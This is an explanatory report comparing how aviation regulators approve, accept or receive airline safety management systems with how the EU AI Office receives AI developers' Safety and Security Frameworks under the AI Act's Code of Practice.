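# How aviation authorities accept safety management systems, and how the EU AI Office receives AI safety frameworks

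## The two documents and the ways a regulator can respond to them

A safety management system (SMS) is an aviation organisation's documented, organisation-wide way of finding hazards, controlling their risks and checking that the controls work. Airlines have them, as do many charter operators and aircraft manufacturers. A Safety and Security Framework is a newer kind of document, in which a developer of the most capable AI models describes how it assesses and limits the large-scale risks of those models. Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI write one and give the European Commission's AI Office access to it. The two have a good deal in common as approaches to risk management, but an aviation authority in many cases has to make a decision about an SMS, while the AI Office does not have to make any decision about a Framework.

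### What an SMS contains

The US rule is the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety Management Systems* (2015), also known as Part 5. Under Part 5, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) amended in 2024, an SMS has four components.

Safety policy is the organisation's written commitment to safety: its objectives, who is responsible for what, how employees report hazards, and which conduct leads to discipline. The accountable executive, who must control the operation's money and staff, signs it. Safety risk management means describing a system, finding its hazards, and analysing, assessing and controlling the risk. Safety assurance means checking afterwards, through monitoring, audits, investigations and a confidential channel for employee reports. Safety promotion means training staff and sharing safety information. The FAA scales these requirements to the organisation. For example,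 a charter company whose only pilot does everything does not need the confidential channel, because the same person would make and receive the reports.

Suppose an airline wants to open a route to an airport with a short runway that drains badly. Before writing the new procedures, its staff describe the operation, including the aircraft, weather, crews, equipment and other parties at the airport. They identify a hazard: in rain, with a tailwind, an aircraft that touches down late may not stop before the runway ends. Part 5 defines risk as a combination of how bad the outcome would be and how likely it is, and the airline judges this risk too high to accept. It therefore writes a control that bans landings on that runway when it is wet and there is a tailwind, and requires a go-around (breaking off the landing and climbing away) if the wheels have not touched the runway by a set point. Before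 the control takes effect, the airline must evaluate whether the remaining risk would be acceptable. It must also tell the airport about the drainage, because the airport can fix it.

Six months later, the airline checks its flight data and finds that crews still land long in the rain more often than it expected. Two pilots have also reported in confidence that the set point is hard to see. The control is not working well enough, so Part 5 requires the airline to put the hazard through risk management again. The airline may choose a point that crews can see or stop flying there in heavy rain. The FAA takes no part in any of these steps, but the airline must produce the evidence when the FAA asks.

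### What a Framework contains

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence and, according to the European Commission, the first comprehensive one in the world (*AI Act*). The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for providers of general-purpose models to show that they meet the Act's duties. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 signatories, plus xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models. It has more than 125 staff across all its tasks (European Commission, *European AI Office*) and began enforcing the rules for these providers on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency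 requirements*, 2026).

Frameworks concern only the few signatories with a model subject to the Act's extra duties for "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computing work. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed the chapter would apply to 5 to 15 providers. They also warned that the threshold might include hundreds of models within a few years.

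A Framework describes at a high level what the developer does and plans to do about systemic risk. It includes a schedule of trigger points, such as reaching a certain amount of training compute or giving more users access to a model. At each point, the developer will run lighter, often automated, evaluations of the model.

The core of the framework is its risk tiers and acceptance criteria. A tier is a measurable level, mainly of capability, and the developer must define at least one that its model has not reached. Every signatory must do this for four risks. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists them as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A hypothetical tier for biological risk might be that the model enables someone with undergraduate biology to complete a step in producing a pathogen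 that they could not complete with a search engine. The developer then describes the mitigations it would need at that tier, such as tighter filtering of outputs and stronger protection against theft of the model. It also estimates when it will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but the developer must give its assumptions.

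The rest of the Framework is about the organisation. The developer sets out who is responsible for managing risk, from the board down to the operational teams, and how it will update the Framework. Once a model is on the market, the developer must review the Framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to think that the Framework, or its own adherence to it, has become inadequate. It must also state whether outsiders, including governments, have any influence on the decision to go ahead with a model, and if so through what process, though it appears to be allowed to say that they have none.

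None of this is specific to one model. For each model, the developer writes a separate Model Report, where it justifies to the AI Office why that model's risks are acceptable.

### How far the likeness goes

An airline's safety manager would recognise most of a Framework. Both documents describe an organisation's own process rather than a single product, and the steps are much the same. The organisation looks for what could go wrong, judges how bad and how likely it is, puts a control in place, monitors whether the control works, and starts again if it does not. Safety promotion has a looser counterpart in the Code's measure on a healthy risk culture. A US airline must have a confidential reporting system, whereas the Code lists internal and anonymous reporting channels only as examples of what a signatory might do.

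The larger difference is that an SMS is tied to a certificate and an AI safety framework is not. The certificate is the airline's permission to fly, and the SMS covers an operation that is running, or about to start, under it. A US airline must maintain its SMS for as long as it holds its authorisation. An AI developer needs no permission from the AI Office to train a model or put one on the market, so the Office has no permission to refuse or suspend. The Office's powers over developers include evaluating their models, requesting information and imposing sanctions, but a developer can start without the Office having used any of them.

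The evidence also differs. The airline in the example can count its long landings, but a developer writing a Framework has to describe, for its highest tier, what it would do about a model it has not yet built. A regulator would have less of a record to check the Framework against.

### Approval, acceptance, declaration, receipt

Regulators deal with documents like these in four ways, listed here from strongest to weakest. Declaration and receipt barely count as responses, because the regulator does not have to answer.

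| | Who must act | What waits on the act | Does silence count as consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approval** | The authority, by an explicit decision | Use of the thing submitted | No |
| **Acceptance** | The authority, by reviewing and then either answering or not objecting | Often use of the thing submitted, sometimes a certificate | Sometimes |
| **Declaration** | The organisation, by signing a statement that it complies | No decision by the authority | The organisation has not asked for consent |
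| **Receipt** | The organisation, by handing over the document | Nothing | No; silence carries no finding either way |

Approval is the easiest response to recognise because it takes an official act. The FAA approves something by letter, by stamp, by issuing operations specifications (the document that sets out what an operator may do) or by some other official act, according to its *General Technical Administrative* (2020), a section of its handbook for inspectors. For example, it approves minimum equipment lists, which name the items that may be out of order when an aircraft departs. For an SMS, aircraft manufacturers must submit an implementation plan for approval, describing how they will meet Part 5. The approval covers the plan, not the finished SMS. Once the SMS is finished, Part 5 only requires manufacturers to supply, on request, the data that demonstrate it meets the rule.

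Acceptance is harder to define, and the FAA's own inspectors have had trouble with it. In *Meaning of the Terms "Acceptable to" and "Accepted by"* (2017), the FAA conceded that its guidance had used the two phrases inconsistently and caused confusion. If a rule uses the words "accepted by the FAA", the organisation must submit the item for review before using it. Acceptance then means that the item meets the FAA's criteria and that the FAA has no objection, not just that the FAA has received it. If the words are "acceptable to the FAA", the FAA does not normally assess the item before use, but the organisation should be able to point to a standard or established practice that supports it. The notice gives the example of a mechanic who tightens bolts by feel. The FAA would not find that acceptable, whether or not an inspector had ever looked at the method, because the industry practice is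 to use a calibrated torque wrench.

This matters for SMSs because the Code of Federal Regulations uses "acceptable to the FAA" for the systems that airlines already had in May 2024. An outsider can't tell from that phrase whether anyone at the FAA had examined a given system. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, uses a similar phrase more strictly. Its *Operation of Aircraft* (2016) requires a specific review before an item counts as "acceptable to the State."

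The other difficulty is that a company cannot tell from the FAA's silence alone whether the agency has accepted its submission. Under the FAA's handbook, an inspector can accept a proposal by taking no action, which indicates that the agency does not object. The same section tells inspectors to keep applicants informed, because a company that hears nothing may wrongly assume tacit acceptance. Some companies try to settle the matter themselves. In a template letter from the repair-station association ARSA, which appears in the trade publication AviationPros, the repair station states that it will assume a manual revision is acceptable if it receives no comments within 30 days. The FAA may or may not have read the revision by then. Not objecting amounts to a decision only if a qualified person has looked at the document, since otherwise the agency has merely received it.

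With a declaration, the organisation itself finds that it complies. US charter operators that held their authorisation before 28 May 2024 have until 28 May 2027 to put an SMS in place and send the FAA a declaration of compliance. They can keep flying, and Part 5 does not make this depend on an FAA finding. European rules also use declarations, but for whole operations. FOCA's *Guidance for Aircraft Operations* (2023) distinguishes commercial air transport operators, which the Swiss authority has certified, from operators that have declared their operation, such as private operators of complex aircraft. A declaration is still worth more than a document alone, because it commits the organisation to a claim that inspectors can check. If they find that the system falls short, the operator has also given its authority an incorrect statement.

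The AI Office only needs to receive a Framework. The developer itself confirms the document and gives the Office unredacted access within five business days. The Office may read it closely, ask questions and act on what it learns, but the developer need not wait for it to do so. Signing the Code is arguably a declaration too, but a weaker one than the charter operator's, because a signatory undertakes to follow the Code, whereas the operator states that its system meets the rule.

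### Accepting a risk and accepting a system

The Code also uses "acceptance" throughout for a decision that developers, not regulators, make about a model's risks. Under Commitment 4 of the European Commission's chapter, each signatory carries out a "systemic risk acceptance determination". It applies the criteria from its own Framework, adds a safety margin for what it may have missed, and decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. If it decides that they are, it may proceed. The presence of acceptance criteria in a Framework therefore doesn't mean that the AI Office has accepted the Framework.

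Aviation also uses "acceptance" for a company's own decisions about risk. Part 5 requires each company to identify which managers may make decisions on "safety risk acceptance", and the airline with the wet runway needed such a decision before its new landing rule took effect. An airline can therefore have both its own acceptance of the risk and the authority's acceptance of the system that produced the judgement, while an AI developer has only its own acceptance of the risk.

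Developers choose how much risk they will tolerate, but they must write down the criteria in advance. CSET sees this as a safeguard that should keep them from adjusting their tolerance when a release is near. It constrains developers more than the practice CSET describes, in which almost all companies had left their thresholds undefined. But a signatory may still update its Framework, including the criteria, as long as the document remains at least state of the art and the signatory records how and why it changed. The signatory then has five business days to give the AI Office the new version, and nobody outside the company has to agree before the new criteria apply. The Office receives a changelog showing that the developer moved a tier.

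## The international rule that an SMS must be acceptable to the State

Aviation authorities review SMSs because Annex 19 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation requires their governments to ensure that the systems are acceptable. The Convention is the 1944 treaty that created ICAO, which sets standards for governments but has no direct power over airlines or manufacturers. Each government writes its own rules for the companies it oversees. Annex 19 leaves governments a lot of room in how to do this, which is one reason national procedures differ so much.

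### How the rule binds governments

ICAO's first provisions on safety management date from 2001. They were spread across separate annexes, such as those on aircraft operations, air traffic services and aerodromes, until Annex 19 brought them together. Annex 19 has applied since 14 November 2013. The second edition, ICAO's *Annex 19 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2016), extended them to the designers and manufacturers of engines and propellers, and applied from 7 November 2019. ICAO adopted Amendment 2 on 23 June 2025, and it has applied since 26 November 2026. According to a shop listing, Dandy Booksellers' *Annex 19*, the third edition came out in November 2025.

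ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025), the letter that sent the new text to governments, describes the standards in an annex as having "conditional binding force". A government must conform to a standard unless it has notified ICAO of a difference between the standard and its own rules or practices. The government classifies each difference by whether its own requirement is stricter, different in character, or less protective. If a country required SMSs but never reviewed them, the difference would fall in the last category. Recommended practices, which use "should" where standards use "shall", are weaker, and governments need not report differences from them.

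ICAO passes these notices on to other governments, but it concedes in the same letter that the notices have often been late or out of date. So if a country has filed no difference, a foreign authority still can't be sure that anyone there reviews SMSs. Since 1999, ICAO has also audited how well governments oversee aviation. It has written new audit questions about SMSs with Amendment 2 in mind, and planned to test them in two audits in 2025. ICAO does not accept or reject any company's SMS itself.

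Silence counts as consent at the international level too, as ICAO warned governments. Amendment 2 would have failed only if a majority of member States had registered disapproval by 4 November 2025. Only 83 of the 193 members had replied when ICAO consulted them on the draft. ICAO's *Annex Amendments That Have Become Effective in 2025* (2025) lists Amendment 2, so no majority objected. Each government then has to pass the changes on. Tanzania's civil aviation authority did this in March 2026 by sending its service providers a two-page circular, *Adoption and Implementation of ICAO Annex 19 (Safety Management)* (2026).

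### Which State judges which organisation

Annex 19 lists the kinds of organisation that need an SMS, which ICAO calls service providers, and specifies which State judges each kind's SMS. An airline's SMS "shall be made acceptable to the State of the Operator", meaning the country where the airline has its principal place of business. An airline therefore needs only one State's acceptance under Annex 19, even if it flies to forty countries. The wording for other service providers is the same except for the State named.

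| Service provider | State that must find its SMS acceptable |
|---|---|
| Airlines and commercial helicopter operators flying internationally | State of the Operator |
| Operators of remotely piloted aircraft certified for international flights (added by Amendment 2) | State of the Operator |
| Training organisations exposed to the risks of flying | State or States that approved the organisation |
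| Maintenance organisations serving the operators above | State or States that approved the organisation |
| Designers of aircraft, engines or propellers | State of Design |
| Manufacturers of aircraft, engines or propellers | State of Manufacture |
| Air traffic service providers | State that designated the provider |
| Certified aerodromes and, since Amendment 2, certified heliports | State that certified the site |

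Under another part of Annex 19, governments must have documented procedures to ensure that organisations meet the requirements before they use the privileges of a certificate. An acceptable SMS is one of those requirements, so a new airline needs one before it starts flying passengers abroad. ICAO adds in a note that nothing in the Annex is meant to transfer the provider's responsibilities to the State, so an airline whose accepted SMS misses a hazard cannot use the acceptance to argue that someone else should have found it.

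Private operators of large or jet aeroplanes, such as a company flying its executives abroad, also need an SMS, but it only has to meet criteria set by the country where the aircraft is registered. Annex 19 does not require that country to find each system acceptable. ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018) allows the country to set its criteria by referring to an industry code of practice that it recognises, and suggests that it might delegate oversight to a third party. This is the closest Annex 19 comes to the EU's arrangement for AI developers, because the operator works from published criteria and may never receive a decision on its own system.

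### What Amendment 2 changed

ICAO moved the sentences about acceptance from the general provisions on SMSs to a separate section, "SMS acceptability", and added the new kinds of operator shown in the table. The core obligation and its wording, "shall be made acceptable to", are unchanged, so a government that had a sound acceptance procedure for airlines before 26 November 2026 does not need a new one.

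The bigger change is to oversight after acceptance. Under the second edition, ICAO only recommended that governments periodically review a service provider's safety performance. A binding standard now requires them to set up mechanisms for assessing each provider's SMS periodically and for monitoring its safety performance. ICAO's slides for a regional meeting in Cairo, *Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2026), mark this as an upgrade from a recommendation. ICAO has not fixed how often the assessments must take place.

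Governments must also now have a policy on when companies with an SMS may resolve certain safety issues internally, to the authority's satisfaction. For example, if an airline finds that its mechanics have been skipping an inspection step, the authority might let the airline investigate and fix the problem itself, then check the result instead of opening an enforcement case. ICAO previously recommended such a policy in its provisions on enforcement, and has now made it a standard in its provisions on surveillance. The policy gives companies a practical reason to want an SMS that their authority trusts.

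The amendment replaced one recommendation with a milder one. ICAO had recommended that governments ensure each provider's safety indicators and targets were acceptable to the State. The new recommendation is that a provider's way of measuring its safety should take account, where appropriate, of how the State measures safety nationally. The 2018 manual still describes a review and acceptance of each provider's indicators, so on this point the guidance is now stricter than the Annex.

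### Acceptance and approval in ICAO's documents

ICAO defines "hazard" and "surveillance" in Annex 19, but not "acceptable". It explains that term in Annex 6, which covers the operation of aircraft, in an attachment on certifying air operators. Under that attachment, as at the FAA, an approval requires a formal act by the State, such as a signature or a certificate, and means the State has found that what was submitted complies.

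ICAO, like the FAA, allows acceptance without an active response. A State may accept a submission by not rejecting any part of it, usually once a defined period has passed. This applies only to something that the State has under review.

Accepting an entire SMS through silence would be hard to defend. Silence may be a reasonable response to a revised manual page, which an inspector can read and find nothing wrong with. But an SMS is a set of processes spread through a company, and a government that had only let a deadline pass could hardly claim to have ensured, through a documented procedure, that the company met the requirements. The attachment is also only guidance, which governments need not follow. Some States make acceptance more demanding, using it as a formal way to ensure that their inspectors have reviewed everything important before the operator gets its certificate.

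ICAO's manual for operations inspectors, Doc 8335, divides certification into five phases: pre-application, formal application, document evaluation, demonstration and inspection, and the issue of the certificate. For an SMS, the important distinction is between reading the documents and watching the company at work. An inspector can read the SMS manual at a desk, but has to visit and ask to find out whether the safety manager knows what to do with a hazard report. Even that visit takes place before the company starts commercial flights.

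### How a government is supposed to judge an SMS

The *Safety Management Manual* (Doc 9859) is ICAO's guidance on putting Annex 19 into practice. It advises governments to set up a process for making sure that each SMS is acceptable, but it gives no pass mark. One approach it suggests is for the government to publish milestones that companies must reach by certain dates.

Before it has an SMS to submit for acceptance, a company compares its existing safety processes with the government's requirements, which ICAO calls a gap analysis, and writes an implementation plan to close the gaps. Annex 19 makes governments responsible for ensuring that companies have such a plan. The plan should include acceptance by the authority as a scheduled task, and ICAO expects the process to go more smoothly if the company and the authority talk early. If the authority first sees the SMS when the company thinks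 it is finished, it will probably find problems that would have been easier to fix earlier.

As part of its review, the authority examines the company's choice of safety performance indicators, which are the measurements the company uses to track its own safety. An airline might count long landings per thousand flights. ICAO suggests that the authority may leave the indicators until later in the process, especially for a company seeking its first certificate, because such a company often has too little data to develop meaningful ones. Targets can come later still, after a period of monitoring has established a baseline. An authority that follows this advice accepts an SMS in stages, some of them well after the company has begun operating.

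The right size for an SMS is a matter of judgement. ICAO wants it to fit the organisation's size and complexity, but warns that a small organisation can do dangerous work. For example, two helicopter pilots who lift loads onto mountainsides may need more capable risk management than a larger company with a simpler operation. Companies may merge their SMS with their systems for quality, security or occupational health. The authority must still be able to "see" the SMS inside the combined system, and ICAO advises authorities to have a policy on which parts they have the power to examine.

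Assessing whether a company is good at noticing its own hazards is harder than checking that an aircraft carries the required fire extinguishers, which an inspector can count. The competencies that ICAO wants authorities to develop include the experience and judgement to assess "performance and effectiveness", as well as negotiation and conflict resolution. ICAO also wants inspectors to win companies' trust, because much of the evidence is data that a company could choose not to share. Winning that trust is in some tension with being ready to refuse a company's SMS. ICAO does not discuss how an inspector who has spent two years helping a company build its SMS should then judge it impartially.

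Inspectors may also reach different conclusions about the same SMS. This can happen within a single authority when a company holds several certificates, for example to fly aircraft and to maintain them, and runs one SMS for both. ICAO advises giving all the inspectors standardised training and common auditing tools, keeping those assigned to the same company in regular contact, and checking how consistent they are.

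### Present, suitable, operating, effective

Authorities have worked together on a more specific test. The Safety Management International Collaboration Group, which the FAA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Transport Canada founded to develop common guidance, judges each part of an SMS on a four-level scale. Authorities elsewhere have adopted the scale, and EASA uses it in its own assessment tool.

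A part of an SMS is *present* if the company has documented it. It is *suitable* if it fits the company's size, the nature and complexity of its work, and the risks involved. It is *operating* if people use it and it produces output, and *effective* if it achieves its purpose.

For example, an inspector might review a new regional airline with four turboprops, two bases and a contractor that loads the baggage. The airline's SMS manual has a procedure for reporting hazards, with a form, the name of the person who receives it, a promise of confidentiality and a time limit for replying, so hazard reporting counts as present.

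The inspector then asks whether this procedure would work at this airline. The form is on paper, in a box in the crew room at the main base. Pilots who start and finish their shifts at the other base would seldom pass it, and the baggage loaders, who are likely to notice a damaged cargo door first, aren't allowed into the crew room. The procedure is present but not suitable. The airline replaces the box with a short form that people can fill in on a phone and lets the contractor's staff use it, changes it can make before it carries any passengers.

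The inspector can judge whether the procedure is operating only after it has been in use. A year into service, the inspector returns and asks for the reports. If the airline has received sixty, assessed each one and replied to the people who sent them, the procedure is operating. If it has received two, the inspector has to find out why. There may have been little to report, but it's more likely that staff don't know about the form or don't believe the promise of confidentiality. The inspector would learn more by talking to a few baggage loaders than by rereading the manual.

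A reporting procedure is effective only if the reports reveal hazards the airline would otherwise have missed and the airline reduces the risk as a result. Receiving and answering sixty reports would not be enough. At the airline with the short, wet runway, the pilots' confidential reports about the touchdown point show that reporting was operating. If the airline then moved the point and its flight data showed fewer long landings, that would be good evidence that reporting was effective.

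A new entrant can only be judged on the first two levels, because the evidence for the others comes from running the operation. It has no flights to report hazards from, so an empty file doesn't show whether staff will report them. The authority should ask staff to walk through an imaginary report, but they may act differently because they know they are being watched. When the authority accepts an SMS before issuing the first certificate, it is therefore judging that the system is well designed for the company and predicting that people will use it. The periodic assessments that Amendment 2 made compulsory may matter more than this original decision, because they show whether the authority was right.

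By contrast, a company that was already operating when its government introduced the requirement probably had parts of an SMS, such as incident reports and internal audits, before anyone used the name. An inspector can judge those parts on all four levels from the start, and should expect more than a good manual.

### From a five-year plan to a plan without dates

An SMS takes years to work properly, so ICAO has long advised companies to build it in stages. The third edition of the manual, from 2013, set out four phases with a suggested duration for each.

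Phase 1 took 12 months. The company named its accountable executive, formed an implementation team, did the gap analysis and wrote the plan. In Phase 2, which also took 12 months, it wrote its safety policy, assigned responsibilities, set up safety committees, and prepared its emergency plan and SMS documents. In Phase 3, which took 18 months, it introduced the operational elements of the SMS, including voluntary hazard reporting, risk assessment, the management of change and indicators for serious events. In Phase 4, which took another 18 months, it extended its data collection to less serious events, widened its audits and completed its staff training. The plan took five years in total, although ICAO described the durations as approximate.

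The order makes sense because a company should know who will read hazard reports before it invites people to send them. But a company that kept to the suggested pace would not have had a voluntary hazard reporting procedure until its third year. That delay might be tolerable for an established airline that already has other ways of learning about problems. It is much harder to justify for a new airline, which needs an acceptable system before it starts operating. A fixed timetable also makes it easy for a company to look compliant, because it can complete every task in a phase without anyone checking whether the results are good.

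ICAO dropped the durations in the fourth edition in 2018. Each company now sets its own timing through a gap analysis and implementation plan, depending on factors such as its resources, what it already has in place, its safety culture and the deadlines attached to its various certificates. ICAO still advises companies to set up a reporting system before a system for analysing the data. It also still says that companies generally implement an SMS in three or four stages, and warns that an effective one may take several years. The plan should now make clear when each part of the SMS counts as successfully implemented.

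Each government now decides whether to impose phases. Canada had brought its airlines in by stages before ICAO's five-year plan appeared, and the FAA has set its own deadlines. Inspectors using the 2013 manual could compare a company's progress with a published schedule. Under the 2018 manual they have to decide whether the company's own schedule is reasonable, so the authority's judgement matters more.

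ICAO originally planned to publish a fifth edition of the manual in the last quarter of 2025. Andrew Belshaw represents the international federation of air traffic controllers on ICAO's Safety Management Panel, the expert group behind Annex 19. Belshaw (2026), in *Report of the ICAO Safety Management Panel (SMP)*, wrote that publication had slipped to the first half of 2026 because of a late final review of Amendment 2 and a shortage of resources. ICAO was trying to publish it before the amendment applied in November. In early November 2026, ICAO's safety management page still described the fourth edition and did not mention a fifth, but parts of the page were about a year out of date, so this is weak evidence that the new edition had not appeared. The delay matters because ICAO refers governments to the manual for guidance on the new periodic assessments, and the fourth edition, from 2018,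 was written seven years before that duty was adopted.

### One company, several authorities

Many companies hold certificates or approvals from more than one country, and they complain that each authority wants to assess the same SMS for itself. ICAO acknowledges that SMS requirements have made this problem worse for companies whose approvals other countries do not recognise. These companies need extra staff and money to get their SMS accepted by each authority and then to host its audits. The work grows when authorities have different or conflicting requirements, or interpret the same requirement differently.

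Annex 19 itself accounts for some of this. An airline has one State of the Operator, but a maintenance organisation's SMS must be acceptable to the "State(s)" that approved the organisation. A company that overhauls engines for airlines in three countries, and holds an approval from each, may therefore need three acceptances, even though it has one workshop, one set of mechanics and one way of reporting hazards. One authority might want hazards recorded in a particular format, while another might insist that the reporting system also cover subcontractors. The company can end up keeping three versions of its SMS manual without making its mechanics any safer.

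The remedy is for one authority to recognise another's acceptance. ICAO divides this recognition into a formal part and a technical part. The formal part is an agreement between governments, which requires diplomatic and legal work. Some pairs and groups of countries have made such agreements, but recognition is not always mutual.

The technical part is to establish that the other authority's acceptance means roughly the same as one's own. ICAO lists five things to compare: the requirements, what each authority expects a company to show in practice, how it evaluates a system, how it measures safety performance, and how it monitors the company afterwards. Annex 19 supplies the common requirements, but ICAO warns that these are not enough to establish equivalence. Two authorities can have the same rule on hazard reporting, yet one may be satisfied with a written procedure while the other wants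 to see a year's reports. If the first authority has used the four-level scale to record that a company's hazard reporting is present and suitable but not yet operating, the second knows more precisely what it would be relying on than if the record only said "accepted".

In Amendment 2, ICAO responded to the complaint by adding notes to the sections on SMS obligations and surveillance. The notes explain that these standards "are not intended to promote duplication" in overseeing companies with approvals from several States. Under ICAO's conventions, a note is not part of the standard it accompanies, so the maintenance company can show the note to its third authority but can't use it to make that authority recognise what the other two have found.

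An authority may also have good reasons to audit a company that another authority has already approved. A government that relies on another's certificates and approvals keeps its own obligations under the Convention, so if the first authority was careless, the second takes on its mistake without having seen the evidence. ICAO therefore asks each authority to understand the other's methods and have confidence in them before relying on its oversight. That takes time and staff, and a small authority may find it easier to audit the company again.

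## How European aviation rules tie the SMS to the certificate

EU countries avoid some of this repeated auditing because they apply the same regulations and recognise one another's certificates. National authorities issue most of those certificates, while EASA drafts the rules, publishes guidance on them and certifies some organisations itself. An airline shows the authority its SMS as part of a larger "management system", alongside its manuals, staff and aircraft. The authority assesses all of them together, then issues or withholds the certificate. No European authority issues a separate licence for an SMS.

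The main law for airlines is *Commission Regulation (EU) No 965/2012* (2012), whose current consolidated version dates from 25 May 2026. Provisions with codes beginning ORO bind operators, and those beginning ARO bind authorities. EASA adds non-binding material on how to meet them, and its *Easy Access Rules for Air Operations* (2026) combine the law and this material in one document.

### What the management system includes

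Transportstyrelsen, the Swedish authority, reproduces the core requirement in *ORO.GEN.200 Management system*. An operator must have a safety policy and clear lines of responsibility, with its accountable manager directly accountable for safety. The other requirements, from managing hazards to training staff, closely match Part 5 in the US.

The main addition is compliance monitoring, where the operator audits itself against the law and its own procedures. The auditors must not be responsible for the work they check, and their manager should have direct access to the accountable manager. EASA has told operators that it avoids the term "SMS" here because it promotes one consolidated set of requirements for managing an organisation. Those requirements are similar for airlines, maintenance companies and manufacturers, so a company with several approvals can run a single system, according to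 EASA's *Safety Management System and Management System*.

How much an operator has to write down depends on whether it is complex. EASA counts an operator as complex if it has more than 20 full-time-equivalent staff in the regulated activity, but a smaller operator can also be complex if its work is risky enough, such as flying offshore or in mountains. The two helicopter pilots in ICAO's warning about small organisations could therefore need the full system. A complex operator should have a safety management manual covering twelve topics, including hazard identification, incident investigation, emergency planning and the management of change.

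### From application to certificate

Suppose the new regional airline with four turboprops is in the EU. Before it applies, it talks to the authority, which explains the process and advises on whether the airline's principal place of business is really in the authority's country. In its guide for airlines that apply to it directly, EASA explains that an airline's main financial functions must be in the same country so that the authorities can exercise "real, effective regulatory control". The airline should then submit its formal application at least 90 days before it intends to start flying.

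The application includes documents showing how the airline will comply. One is a statement, signed by the accountable manager, that the airline will always follow the rules and its own documentation. Others describe the airline's facilities, lines of responsibility and procedures. The airline must also propose a procedure for handling later changes that do not need the authority's prior approval.

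The authority next checks whether the airline matches its documents. The UK kept this part of the EU system when it left the EU, and the UK CAA's *AMC1 ARO.GEN.310(a) Initial certification procedure* sets out the steps. The authority assesses the management system, reviews the operations manual and audits the airline at the airline's premises. It should also either require one or more demonstration flights, operated as if they were commercial, or inspect a flight at the earliest opportunity.

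If the inspector notices the badly placed box of hazard report forms during the audit, he or she raises a finding, a formal record that the airline does not comply. The authority closes the finding once the airline switches to the phone form. Under ARO.GEN.310, the authority issues the certificate when it is satisfied that the airline complies, so a badly designed reporting procedure can delay the first flight.

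The rule is more explicit for companies that manage the continuing airworthiness of aircraft by planning their maintenance and keeping their records. The UK CAA's *CAMO.B.310 Initial certification procedure* requires the authority to record every finding and confirm it to the company in writing. The company must correct every finding before it gets its first certificate. The authority must also meet the accountable manager at least once, to make sure he or she understands why the company has to sign a statement that it will follow its own procedures. The meeting is a sensible precaution, because a consultant may have written the company's manual.

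The certificate is an approval of the whole organisation, and issuing it means the authority has judged that the management system complies. The authority does not issue a separate letter accepting the SMS. If the SMS later deteriorates, the authority acts against the certificate, as it would if the airline stopped training its pilots.

EU law also sets requirements for the authority. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 965/2012* requires the authority to have enough staff to do its work, with the necessary knowledge, experience and training. The authority can give certification tasks to an outside body only if that body is a "qualified entity". EASA's *Draft Annex to draft Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) …/…*, a proposed revision of the air operations rules, would require the authority to assess the outside body at the start and continually afterwards, and to include that body's work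 in its internal audits. These requirements make it harder for an authority to issue certificates without anyone qualified to examine the applicants, but they don't guarantee that an inspector can tell a good SMS from a bad one.

### Changes after certification

Under ORO.GEN.130, a certified airline needs the authority's prior approval for any change that affects the lines of responsibility and accountability or the safety policy in its management system. It handles other changes under a procedure that it proposed with its application and that the authority approved. It also needs approval to change that procedure; otherwise it could gradually widen the range of changes it can make without approval.

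When an airline changes its criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable, it is doing roughly what an AI developer does when it moves a risk tier in its Framework. Risk management is not one of the two elements that ORO.GEN.130 singles out, but the guidance on that rule gives changes to "safety policy and procedures" as a typical example of what may require approval. Whether the airline needs approval before changing its criteria therefore depends on where it has written them and on the procedure that its authority approved. Even for a certified airline, the authority does not necessarily approve every such change.

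### Acceptable and alternative means of compliance

The law is general; ORO.GEN.200, for instance, requires an operator to monitor its compliance but does not specify who should run the monitoring. EASA supplies such details in acceptable means of compliance (AMCs), which its *Annexes to the draft Commission Regulation on ‘Air Operations’* define as "non-binding standards" that illustrate how to comply with the law. An operator that follows an AMC can expect its authority to agree that it has met the rule. Much of the detail above comes from AMCs, including the 20-person threshold and the twelve topics of the safety manual.

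A certified operator may choose a different method, but ORO.GEN.120 requires it to get the authority's approval first. For example, an airline with thirty employees might want its head of crew training to run compliance monitoring as well. Under EASA's AMC, the compliance monitoring manager should not be one of the people in charge of flight operations, crew training, ground operations or airworthiness. The airline would have to describe its alternative in full, include any changes to its manuals, and show that the arrangement still meets the law. It might propose that an outside auditor check the training department. According to the UK CAA's *ARO.GEN.120 Means of compliance*, the authority analyses the documents, and inspects the airline if it considers this necessary, before approving the alternative.

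Like an AMC, the Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet a general legal duty, and the Commission has assessed it as a whole. But an AMC is far more specific than most of the Code. For example, an inspector can check in a few minutes whether the head of crew training is also the compliance monitoring manager.

### Operators that only declare their activity

Under EASA's current published text of ORO.DEC.100, two groups of European operators can submit a declaration instead of holding a certificate. The first group flies complex motor-powered aircraft, such as business jets, without selling transport. The second group is commercial specialised operators, who fly for purposes other than carrying passengers or cargo, such as aerial photography or crop spraying. Some commercial specialised work is risky enough to need an authorisation as well.

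The operator sends a completed standard form to the authority before it starts operating. It must keep the information accurate, submit an amended declaration when something changes, and tell the authority when it stops operating. According to EASA's *Who must submit a declaration?* (2017), it doesn't have to declare each flight, and one declaration can cover both commercial and non-commercial work with complex aircraft. If it uses an alternative means of compliance, it only has to notify the authority, whereas a certified airline must wait for approval.

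When the declaration form arrives, ARO.GEN.345 requires the authority only to check that it contains the necessary information and to acknowledge receipt. EASA's *ARA.DTO.100 Declaration to the competent authority*, a parallel rule for flying schools that declare their activity, provides for the same check and acknowledgement, and for a reference number. North Macedonia is not in the EU but applies these rules, and its authority replies with a standard letter, according to the MKD CAA's *Specialised Operations SPO*. If a form is incomplete or suggests that the operator does not comply, the authority must follow up and may inspect.

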